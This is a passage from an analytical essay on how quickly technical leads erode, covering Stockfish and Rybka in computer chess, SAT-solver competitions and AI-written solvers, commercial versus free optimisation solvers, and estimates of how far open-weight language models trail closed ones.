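The 59–41 result against Reckless corresponds to about 63 Elo points, but the two engines are much closer by other measures. In the league that decided who reached the 2026 final, Stockfish scored 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. In the 2026 ratings for Chess324, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, Stockfish 18 led with 3,827 points, six ahead of an earlier version of Reckless and 26 ahead of the fifth engine, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*. Both engines' ratings have a margin of error of three points, so the order of the first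 two is not quite certain. TCEC's difficult openings and powerful hardware probably reveal differences that the rating list does not show.

Reckless first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024. It finished 22nd in a tournament in spring 2025 and 8th in another that autumn, and reached the final a few months later. Having NNUE early did not keep KomodoDragon near the top. In 2025 it dropped out of TCEC's top division for the first time, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*.

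A steady supply of small improvements explains Stockfish's long run of victories better than any single neural idea. The run began before NNUE, and rivals adopted NNUE within months. Leela's developers changed to transformers in 2022, but Leela has not won a TCEC final since. In the Stockfish developers' own tests, the largest gains measured for versions 17, 18 and 19 over the previous main release were 44 to 46 points. These gains come from matches between versions of Stockfish and may be smaller against other engines, but each is larger than the 26 points between first and fifth place on the Chess324 list. Several rivals could have caught up with one good release if Stockfish's developers had stopped.

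## How do new techniques spread among SAT solvers?

Developers of SAT solvers often start from a recent winner's code, because the main annual competition requires entrants to publish their source code. In contrast, most chess engines that adopted NNUE kept their own code. From 2015 to 2025 no team won two years in a row, but every winner since 2020 has included Kissat or CaDiCaL, two SAT solvers from Armin Biere's research group.

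### How a solver searches

A SAT solver looks for values, true or false, that make a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations, known as literals, with "or", and every clause needs at least one true literal. Here is a formula with three clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

1. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d
2. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d
3. b ∨ d

Four variables allow 16 combinations, but n variables allow 2ⁿ, so a solver cannot try them all when n is large. No known method solves every formula efficiently. Formulas from practical problems, such as checking a circuit design, tend to be much easier than random ones, and modern solvers can handle some with millions of variables.

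Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). On the example, a CDCL solver might begin by guessing that a is true. Every clause still has two undecided literals, so this guess doesn't force any other values. The solver then guesses that b is true, which satisfies clause 3, and then that c is true. Now only making d true can satisfy clause 1, so the solver does that, a step called propagation. This leaves every literal in clause 2 false, which is a conflict.

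The solver looks for the cause of the conflict. Since d cannot be both true and false, clauses 1 and 2 can both hold only if a or c is false. The solver adds this as a new clause, ¬a ∨ ¬c. The guess about b did not contribute, so the solver jumps back to the point where it had only guessed a, and the new clause immediately makes c false. It then guesses again that b is true, which completes a solution.

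An older solver, without clause learning, would have undone only its latest guess. On a large formula, it could run into the same conflict again for many combinations of irrelevant guesses. The learned clause rules out all those combinations at once. If a formula has no solution, a CDCL solver eventually reaches a conflict that does not depend on any guess.

### From GRASP to Glucose

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced CDCL in 1996 with their solver GRASP. According to *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), GRASP chose each guess by trying to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computation.

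Chaff, a solver from 2001, greatly reduced the computation needed for propagation and guessing. A clause cannot force a value until all its literals but one are false, so Chaff watches only two literals in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It chooses guesses with a rule called VSIDS, which gives each variable a score that rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and decays over time. Chaff guesses the variable with the highest score, which keeps the search on variables involved in recent conflicts.

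Rivals had Chaff's ideas within about a year. Biere modeled Limmat on Chaff before Chaff's source code was available, and Limmat won the 2002 competition by a single formula in a tie-break. BerkMin, described in a March 2002 paper, already improved on Chaff's scoring.

MiniSat followed in 2003. Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson left out features they considered redundant, so other people could easily read and change the code. SAT-Race's *Results* for 2006 list 16 solvers, three with MiniSat in their names. One was MiniSat itself, which won, and another came from Cadence, a chip-design software company.

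SatELite spread even more easily because nobody had to change a solver to use it. It simplifies a formula before the search starts and passes the result to the solver in the standard file format. SatELite combined with MiniSat won by a wide margin in 2005, and many later winners copied the arrangement. MiniSat's developers built simplification into the version that won in 2008.

Rsat won in 2007 with phase saving and frequent restarts. When a solver with phase saving jumps back, it remembers the values it erases and tries them first next time. In the example, it would again guess that b is true. This preserves solutions to parts of the formula that the conflict did not affect. Biere and colleagues report that phase saving then became standard in all solvers.

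Glucose addressed the problem of which learned clauses to keep. Solvers learn so many that they become slow unless they delete most of them. In 2009, Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon proposed counting the decision levels in a learned clause, which are the guesses under which its literals got their values. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬c has two levels, since a was the first guess and c the third. A clause with 20 literals can also have just two. Clauses with few levels tend to be useful again sooner, so Glucose keeps them. Audemard and Simon did not immediately lose their advantage by publishing this measure, since Glucose won in 2011 and 2012. Glucose later became the basis of the MapleSAT solvers, which won every year from 2016 to 2019.

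Biere's PrecoSAT won in 2009 as the first solver to simplify the formula repeatedly during the search. CryptoMiniSat won with the same general approach a year later. But this technique is harder to copy well than phase saving, because each simplification takes time away from the search and developers have to experiment to find when to run it and for how long.

Some published techniques took much longer to succeed. Bounded variable addition, published in 2012, shortens a formula by introducing a new variable. Suppose each of a, b and c appears in one clause with d and in another with e, which makes six clauses. With a new variable x, five are enough: ¬x ∨ a, ¬x ∨ b, ¬x ∨ c, x ∨ d and x ∨ e. In 2023, Andrew Haberlandt and Harrison Green won the competition with a version that had a better rule for choosing between equally good replacements.

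### What entrants must publish

Under the SAT Competition's current rules, entrants must make their source code available for research and write a one- or two-page description that covers any non-standard techniques. If the licence allows it, anyone can build on another team's code without asking permission or listing its authors. The main limit is that nobody can enter a program that just bundles solvers by different teams.

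The solver must also produce a proof whenever it reports that a formula has no solution, and it is disqualified if it gives a wrong answer. This helps people who modify a program they didn't write, because they can check its answers without understanding all of its code.

The SAT Competition publishes entrants' solvers soon after announcing the results. In 2025 entrants had to submit their solvers by 7 May, and the organisers presented the results on 14 August and put the solvers, descriptions and test formulas online on 25 August (SAT Competition, 2025). If the next deadline also falls in early May, rivals have about eight months to study and improve on the winner. SAT developers have one official comparison a year and test their ideas on old competition formulas in between, whereas Stockfish's developers get results from Fishtest all year.

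The early competitions did not require source code. Forklift dominated in 2003 and came first in 2004, but Johannes Kepler University Linz could not get a copy for its later collection, *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*. The university had BerkMin and Siege, another strong early solver, only as compiled programs, which run but are hard to study or change.

By 2011, only solvers with published source code could win prizes in the main track, but the 2012 SAT Challenge accepted compiled programs to attract companies. Even so, Glucose was the fastest entrant that did not combine several solvers.

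The 2011 competition also had a track for small changes to MiniSat, which organisers had first tried in 2009. Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel's *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* states that the organisers hoped to attract students and to find out which individual changes made solvers faster. It notes that most recent advances had taken fewer than ten lines of code each, and gives phase saving as an example. A rival could add a change that small in a day, even if its inventor had spent months finding it. Today's competition has a similar track for changes to CaDiCaL.

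### Three decades of winners on the same computers

Some researchers doubt that the techniques introduced after MiniSat matter much. Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who created GRASP, are among those who have argued that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum partly to answer them. They collected past winners, repaired the old code to run on a modern system, and gave each solver 5,000 seconds per formula on identical processors from 2016.

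*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) lists how many formulas each program solved. The table shows some of these counts for two competitions with 400 formulas each.

| Solver | Year | Solved from 2022 set | Solved from 2023 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 | 1992 | 14 | 51 |
| GRASP | 1997 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat | 2006 | 147 | 125 |
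| Glucose | 2011 | 191 | 165 |
| MapleCOMSPS | 2016 | 237 | 181 |
| Kissat | 2020 | 276 | 220 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 284 | 223 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk | 2022 | 281 | 232 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL | 2023 | 272 | 285 |

Kissat solved nearly twice as many of the 2022 formulas as MiniSat on the same hardware, so software accounts for a large improvement after 2006. Biere and colleagues found that progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

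GRASP's main idea was clause learning, but it did worse than Boehm1, which didn't use it. Clause learning became powerful on large formulas only after Chaff made the rest of the search fast. Someone comparing the programs in 1997 might have had little reason to copy GRASP, even though nearly every later winner depends on clause learning.

The museum's curators acknowledge that they have an interest in the outcome, because all of them have entered or organised the competition. They also point out that developers tune new solvers on formulas from earlier competitions, which gives a 2022 solver an unfair advantage on the 2021 formulas. The 2022 formulas are a better test of the solvers from 2020 to 2022, because none of those solvers' developers had seen them. The 2022 winner solved three fewer of these formulas than the 2021 winner. Tuning cannot explain the much larger gap between MiniSat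 and Kissat on the same formulas.

The 2023 results show how much the choice of formulas matters. SBVA-CaDiCaL beat the previous winner by 53 formulas on the 2023 set but trailed it by nine on the 2022 set. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 2023 formulas, more than any winner from 2020 to 2022. Teams supply many of the formulas, so Biere and colleagues ask whether several teams had focused on the same kinds of problem and submitted formulas that suited their new techniques.

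On a collection of 5,355 formulas from past competitions, the four winners from 2020 to 2023 each solved between 3,886 and 3,953, a difference of less than 2%. A gold medal can therefore reflect a very small lead.

### How long a winner stays ahead

Kissat won in 2020. A French team took its code, changed how it chose its guesses, and won in 2021. Another team added random walks, which change a few values at a time in search of a solution, and won in 2022. MapleSAT had a similar history, and a different team won with a version of it each year from 2016 to 2019.

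In these cases the winning team kept first place for about a year. A rival who starts from the winner's program already matches it and needs only one more useful improvement to pull ahead. The actual lead may be shorter than a year, because a rival can have a better solver by January and still have to wait until summer for the official results.

An old leader often remains the best choice for some problems. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, compared the winners from 2023 to 2026 on 189 families of formulas, with a ten-minute limit per formula. The 2024 winner was the best of the four on 32.0% of the families, and the 2026 winner was the best on 20.6%.

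Biere's record suggests that skill lasts longer than any one technique. Biere won with Limmat in 2002, PrecoSAT in 2009 and Lingeling in 2013 and 2014, and with co-developers on Kissat in 2020 and 2024. The later wins came after many of the group's earlier methods were public. University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that the new Kissat took all three gold medals in the main track, for satisfiable formulas, unsatisfiable formulas and both together. The runners-up were far behind, although they were built on earlier versions of Kissat.

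Part of this skill is engineering that a short description cannot fully convey. Johannes Kepler University Linz's *Kissat SAT Solver* describes the program as a more compact rewrite of CaDiCaL with better data structures and better scheduling of simplifications. The search techniques that people usually credit for Kissat's success in 2020 were also first explored in CaDiCaL.

Other people have won repeatedly too. Chu-Min Li co-authored the clause-simplification technique behind the 2017 winner and the winning solvers of 2022 and 2025. Green, who won in 2023, won the ranking for satisfiable formulas in 2026. Repeat winners may win partly because they enter more often, and Biere's group has usually lost the title within a year or two. Repeat winners seem to find the next improvement more often than others do, and this advantage seems to last only while they keep working. Glucose's developers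 returned in 2022 with a new version that won no medal. One of them described it on a page at LaBRI (2022), a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, as a first step in rebooting the solver.

Judging by their names, at least 12 of the 22 solvers plotted in Codel, Fazekas and colleagues' *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* were versions of Kissat. Building on the same solver makes it easy for entrants to copy one another's improvements, but it may also leave fewer people working on entirely different designs.

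### Solvers written by AI

The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was a version of Kissat that its developers had improved with large language models. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes using DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. Most of the changes were to a single function, which selects the guessing rule after a restart. The solver solved 327 of 400 formulas, against 321 for the solver from Biere's group. It solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the group's solver (173 against 163) but four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

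Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia gave AI more freedom in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. Their system, SATLUTION, started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the program. The system then checked the new solver's answers and proofs, ran it on the 400 formulas from 2024, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes, and returned the results to the models.

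After 70 cycles of SATLUTION, Yu and colleagues tested its best solvers on the 2025 competition formulas, which the system had never used. Three of the solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. Yu and colleagues call these rivals human-designed, but the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was also made using AI, so the result compares two ways of using AI. SATLUTION did not take part in the competition.

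The system also needed human guidance. In an early trial of 20 cycles without written rules about correct solver design, seven attempts failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Sun and colleagues had earlier used language models to rewrite only selected parts of a simple solver. Their AutoSAT beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas and Kissat on four.

Green and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write solvers from scratch, each for one family of formulas. They gave it 80% of a family's formulas for practice and tested its solver on the rest. A solver took an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average. On 64% of the families, the new solver beat whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the practice formulas. Its score, which combines speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas, was on average five times as good when the time to check answers was included.

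GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these specialised solvers without general internet access, combining methods from decades of published research rather than relying on new algorithms. Of the solvers, 57.5% used CDCL. One recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved by counting that the rooks could not fit. A language model can thus do much of the reading and programming that used to slow the copying of published techniques, at least when a program can check the results. The specialised solvers are less reliable outside their own families. One was 10,000 times worse than the standard solvers on its test set because that set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the practice formulas included none like it.

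In 2026 Green and colleagues entered a general solver that combined more than a hundred early versions of these specialists, and it came first in the ranking for satisfiable formulas. The rules allow such combinations if the entrants wrote all the parts themselves.

The overall winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds interchangeable parts of a formula so that the solver doesn't search equivalent cases again. An entry combining the two had won no medal in 2025. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, reports that the new combination solved 276 formulas. SAtRes won the parallel track by adding Satsuma to its own solver with help from two of the tool's developers, so it didn't have to wait for the winner's code, as rivals usually do.

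### Private solvers

These results don't cover companies' private solvers. Companies use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and a company could have had a better technique for years before an academic team found it. Nvidia described how SATLUTION works but did not release its solvers, so Green and colleagues left them out of their comparison. The teams that held one-year leads in the competition had agreed to publish their code, which sellers of commercial optimisation solvers have good reason not to do.

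## How long have closed-source programs and trade secrets stayed ahead?

Rybka, a chess engine sold without its source code, led the rating lists for almost five years from December 2005. Anonymous programmers twice released engines apparently reconstructed from it, and Rybka lost its lead to a program that drew on the second. Companies that sell optimisation solvers, which businesses use to plan deliveries or power generation, also keep their code private. In 2026 their programs were still well ahead of the free ones.

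### Rybka's lead

Vasik Rajlich began work on the chess engine Rybka in March 2003, according to *Rybka Read Me File* (2005), the notes for the first test version. He released that version in December 2005, six months after Fabien Letouzey published the code of the strong engine Fruit 2.1. Rajlich said openly that he had gone through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards" and taken many things from it. He is quoted in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)* (2012), a defence of Rybka by the computer scientist Søren Riis. Riis argues that Fruit mattered less for new ideas than for expressing old ones cleanly and efficiently. Other programmers learned from it too. The commercial engine HIARCS made its biggest gain in twelve years about six months after Fruit 2.1 was released.

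Rybka was soon far ahead of Fruit. In *CCRL Blitz*, Kryukov's rating list of free engines in fast games gave Rybka's first version 2,944 points, 71 more than a later version of Fruit. In late 2006, the list in *Rybka's immortal game* rated Rybka 2.2 at 2,972, the second-placed engine at 2,853 and Fruit at 2,820. By the Elo formula, Rybka's 119-point lead over second place means an expected score of about 66%. Banks (2009) reported in *CCRL update (23rd January 2009)* that Rybka 3 was still 90 points ahead of its nearest rival on a single processor and 75 ahead on four.

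### Decompiled copies

Buyers of a closed-source program receive machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out. This code lacks the programmer's comments and variable names, but it must contain the method or the program would not run. A patient programmer can decompile it, which means working backwards to readable source code.

Strelka appeared in May 2007, 17 months after Rybka's first version, under the name of an unknown programmer, Yuri Osipov. Chess programmers immediately suspected that it was based on Rybka, because it solved test positions in a very similar way. Riis describes Strelka as an admitted clone of Rybka's first version. When Strelka's source code came out in January 2008, anyone could read how that version worked, but Rajlich had spent two years improving on it, and Rybka kept its lead.

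IPPOLIT was a more serious threat. It came out in May 2009, less than a year after Rybka 3, with its source code and a list of invented authors. Rajlich called it "disassembled Rybka 3 with changes". He had an interest in saying so, but other programmers also treated the two engines as related. Riis adds that someone posing as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman had tricked Rajlich by email into revealing how he tuned Rybka's evaluation of positions.

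Robert Houdart released Houdini in May 2010, the same month Rybka 4 went on sale. He acknowledged that Houdini would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from IPPOLIT and Stockfish. Early in 2011, Houdini beat Rybka 4 by 23.5 to 16.5 in a 40-game match (*Free Houdini beats commercial Rybka 23.5-16.5*). That score corresponds to a lead of about 61 Elo points, although luck can greatly affect the result over only 40 games.

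The rating lists are little help in dating the change more exactly. The testers behind one of the main lists had refused to include Houdini because of its "dubious origins" (*CCRL rating lists updated (30th December 2010)*, 2010). Their June 2011 list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, had the open-source Stockfish first with 3,287 points and Rybka 4.1 second with 3,263. The margins of error were just over 20 points for both (Banks, 2011, *Ray's FRC ratings updated*), so the two engines were roughly level.

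Rybka thus led for four and a half to five years, though no single version led that long. The lead lasted while Rajlich improved the program faster than others could reconstruct it. After Rybka 3, he took almost two years to release the next major version, and in the second of those years his rivals could study IPPOLIT's code.

Rivals could also learn from Rybka without decompiling it. Riis describes programmers playing many games, sometimes millions, against a stronger engine and tuning their own to play like it. Rajlich thought ideas moved easily between chess engines because the engines all worked in much the same way.

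### The ruling against Rybka

In June 2011 the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, ruled that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and an older engine, Crafty. The ICGA annulled Rybka's titles, banned Rajlich for life and demanded that he return trophies and prize money from 2007 to 2010 (*Rybka disqualified and banned from World Computer Chess Championships*, 2011).

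Rajlich replied that he had used many of Fruit's ideas but written his own code, and that much of the "Rybka code" in the evidence was not Rybka's, according to ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*. Riis points out that Rybka's notes had thanked Fruit from the start. He also cites a test of how often engines choose the same move, in which Rybka's first version was less like Fruit than several other engines were like Rybka. But Riis concedes that a program with copied code may still play differently, so the test cannot settle the matter. ChessBase, which published Riis's defence, also sold Rybka.

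The ICGA stood by its decision. Its president, David Levy, co-wrote *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, which repeats that the allegations were true. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the world chess federation, faulted the ICGA for making the ban last for life.

With Fruit's published source code available, Rajlich needed six months to produce a stronger chess engine, Rybka, whether he took code or only ideas. Rybka's source was closed, so programmers who wanted its methods had to wait for someone to decompile it.

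### How fast industrial secrets leak

The delays before Strelka and IPPOLIT were not unusual for industry. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of 100 American firms, which he called the first systematic evidence on how fast technological information reaches rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

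Rivals can learn such information from employees who change jobs, engineers' conference talks, shared suppliers, and patent applications that describe inventions in detail. They can also buy a product and reverse-engineer it, as Strelka's author apparently did with Rybka.

Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, which is earlier than when they had a competing product. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to estimate how long firms take to build on one another's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures include the time to do and publish the new work, so they don't contradict Mansfield's.

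Companies nevertheless value secrecy. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed American industrial research laboratories in 1994. On average, managers considered secrecy effective for about half of their new products, being first to market for about half, and patents for about a third. Secrecy can be useful even if it fails after a year, because the company has that year to sell the product and work on the next one.

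### What optimisation solvers do

A mixed-integer solver looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. A delivery company, for example, cannot buy 2.4 trucks. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which gives a much easier problem called a linear program. Suppose the answer is 2.4 trucks at a cost of $90,000. No real plan can then cost less than $90,000. The solver next splits the problem in two. With at most two trucks, the easier problem gives a minimum of $97,000. With at least three, it gives a plan in whole numbers for $95,000. Every plan with two trucks or fewer costs more than that, so the solver discards those plans and has proved that $95,000 is the lowest possible cost. Large problems can need millions of such splits. A solver's quality depends largely on how well it avoids them by simplifying the problem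 beforehand, finding good plans early and adding constraints that rule out fractional answers.

### The gap between commercial and free solvers

The best-known commercial solvers are Gurobi, IBM's CPLEX and FICO's Xpress. COPT, from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations, joined them in 2019. SCIP and HiGHS are the leading open-source solvers from universities and research institutes.

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has compared solvers in public since the 1990s. One of his tests uses 240 problems from a public library, MIPLIB 2017, with a limit of two hours per problem. He averages the times t with a shifted geometric mean,

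(∏ (t + 10))^(1/N) − 10

where N is the number of problems and times are in seconds. The shift of ten seconds stops very easy problems from dominating the result. The table gives each solver's average as a multiple of the fastest one's. The 2022 figures come from Mittelmann's *State-of-the Art in Numerical Optimization Software* and the others from Mittelmann (2019), *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk that he updated in 2026.

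| Test | Gurobi | COPT | HiGHS | SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 2.34 | 9.15 | 9.72 |
| 2023 | 1 | 1.54 | 8.83 | 10.9 |
| After October 2025 | not tested | 1 | 7.36 | 9.93 |

COPT pulled away from the free solvers while it closed in on Gurobi. HiGHS was 3.9 times as slow as COPT in 2022, 5.7 times in 2023 and 7.4 times in the latest test, though another run, dated 30 November 2025 in *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, gives 6.6. HiGHS appears to be catching up in the table because the last row has a different leader.

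These ratios probably understate the gap, because benchmarkers usually count an unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, and the free solvers leave more problems unsolved. In the latest test, COPT solved 219 of the 240 problems, HiGHS 162 and SCIP 136.

Gurobi is missing because vendors have gradually withdrawn from public comparison. In 2018 Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, based on a selection of 99 of the 240 problems. It apologised, but IBM and FICO had their results taken down, and Mittelmann removed Gurobi's as well. Gurobi later returned to the tests and left again in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Many licences also forbid customers to publish comparisons.

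GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) gets around this restriction by pooling the results of COPT, CPLEX and Xpress. GAMS, which sells software for describing optimisation problems, gave each solver ten minutes on each of 233 problems in October 2026. On average, the commercial solvers found the best answer and proved it was the best for 180 problems. Taking the worst commercial result on each problem lowers the total to 144. HiGHS solved 128 and SCIP solved 82.

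The gap in speed can be converted into a lag in years. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial solvers from about 2001 and 2020 on the same computer. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, better algorithms had made the solvers about 50 times as fast, or 22% faster each year. Hardware had become about 20 times as fast, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. At 22% a year, a 7.4-fold advantage takes about ten years to build up. This estimate is rough because the paper used a different selection of problems and a longer time limit. The old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 MIPLIB problems within a day, so today's free solvers are well beyond the commercial ones of 2001.

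### Why the commercial lead lasts

A compact idea can spread quickly even among rivals who write their own code, as neural evaluation did after Stockfish adopted it. A commercial solver's advantage, however, comes from many techniques, each of which helps with only some problems. Koch and colleagues mention new ways to find early solutions, detect symmetry and learn from dead ends, among many others. They say each new idea affects a smaller share of problems than the last. The techniques also depend on one another. For instance, removing some variables before the search may allow another step to remove more. A rival who copies one technique may therefore not get the same benefit from it.

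To find and tune such techniques, developers need many realistic problems, which customers supply. Koch and colleagues mention a collection kept for Xpress that includes a linear program with more than 200 million variables. They also cite a study of CPLEX's progress that used 2,928 problems, twelve times as many as the MIPLIB benchmark. Customers' problems often contain confidential business data, so developers of free solvers cannot simply ask for them. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much of the lead comes from these collections.

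The work also takes years of paid labour. GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022) says that companies specialising in continuous improvement dominate the field, and that academic researchers can build careers more easily on nonlinear problems. HiGHS's newsletter reports a grant from a charitable foundation and income from a contract with a British energy operator. In 2018, FICO's developers published how they had made Xpress search on several processor cores. HiGHS gained a parallel search of this kind only in 2026, according to GAMS. Secrecy cannot explain all of that delay, because the general method was public.

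Well-funded teams have caught up much faster. Two former CPLEX developers, Zonghao Gu and Ed Rothberg, helped found Gurobi and presented its first results in late 2008. The company was then 18 months old, and Mittelmann recounts in *Evaluating Optimization Software* that they had spent nine of those months writing the code. Gurobi overtook CPLEX within the next decade. Four years after its launch, COPT had come within a factor of 1.54 of Gurobi. Neither team had its rivals' source code, but Gu and Rothberg knew from experience what worked.

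Decompiling has not had the same effect on solvers as on chess engines, even though customers have compiled copies of the solvers. Hobbyists could give away a reconstructed chess engine under false names and risk little. A company that sold a reconstructed solver would be easy to sue, and businesses would hesitate to rely on one from an anonymous source.

The commercial lead is also weaker when it comes to finding good solutions quickly. Nvidia's open-source solver cuOpt does this with a graphics processor, an approach that commercial vendors had largely not pursued. GAMS scores this by how far a solver's best solution is from the optimum, averaged over the ten minutes, so lower is better. Between March and October 2026, cuOpt's score on the same type of chip fell from 0.0887 to 0.0088, while the commercial solvers' average in October was 0.0122. The set-up gave cuOpt some help, because it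 ran with 20 processor threads and the others with ten, as GAMS (2026) later noted. Proving that a solution is the best possible still depends on the older techniques, and cuOpt managed that proof for only 86 problems, fewer than half the commercial average.

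## How far behind the best closed language models are the open ones?

Open-weight language models, which anyone can download, are two to ten months behind the best closed models, according to measurements from 2026. These measurements differ in which tests they use and in how close an open model must come to count as level. By a rough estimate, free optimisation solvers are much further behind their commercial rivals, at ten years.

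Most of the closed models in these comparisons come from OpenAI (GPT and the o series), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. Since then the strongest have mostly been Chinese, including DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, so the recent figures also show roughly how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

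### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, works much like an Elo rating in which the opponents are benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores it has collected. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

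In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the dates on which any model and any open-weight model first reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), although the headline figure was three months. The lag varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

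The later average lag of four months, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, comes from comparing the best open and closed models day by day. The capability gap averaged 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the earlier period the gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. This is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because a four-month lag is well within the earlier study's interval, and that study averaged over levels of capability rather than days.

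The definition of catching up makes a larger difference. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. If an open model must score higher to count as caught up, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out. But the interval for its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so Kimi K2.6 might be the better model.

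To allow for noise in the scores, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample of the real benchmark scores, in which a score can appear more than once, and refits the index. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these re-estimates. It can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably better, and this is more likely when the scores are noisier. If the open model has to score higher to count as level, it is matched with an older, weaker closed model, and the average lag rises from four months to six. Four months is close to the shortest lag that the data allow, and six is the better single guess.

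### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so those questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Testers keep the questions in a private benchmark secret.

In a 2026 comparison, analysts estimated that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. They used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. The estimates are based on about 110 of these intervals.

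The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train harder for well-known tests, for example by using many similar tasks. Epoch AI also suspects this, and warns that its figures may therefore understate the lag.

The private figures may be too high, however. To keep their questions secret, several testers run Chinese open models on another company's servers rather than use the developer's own service. A faulty set-up there can weaken the model slightly without anyone noticing. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage on the private tests, which would lengthen the measured lag if it helped their models pass earlier. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the analysts had to judge which intervals to keep. They left most of these judgements to Claude Opus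 4.7 and overruled some.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a benchmark that few developers had reason to prepare for. It tests visual and spatial reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, using 60 photos from three builds. Open models were about seven months behind closed ones, which is between the two ranges. The lag in real work could be longer, because even private benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, and developers train on many such tasks.

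All these comparisons also leave out closed models that outsiders cannot test, so they may understate the lag.

### DeepSeek-R1 by two methods

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The lag was 4.3 months by one method and 8.5 months by another.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores are from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. R1's lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months. Counting back 130 days from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI launched o1-preview, an early version of o1.

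In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measure how long open models take to match a closed one. They combined several reasoning benchmarks into one score, giving the best result on each benchmark 100 points. DeepSeek's R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, but an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's launch.

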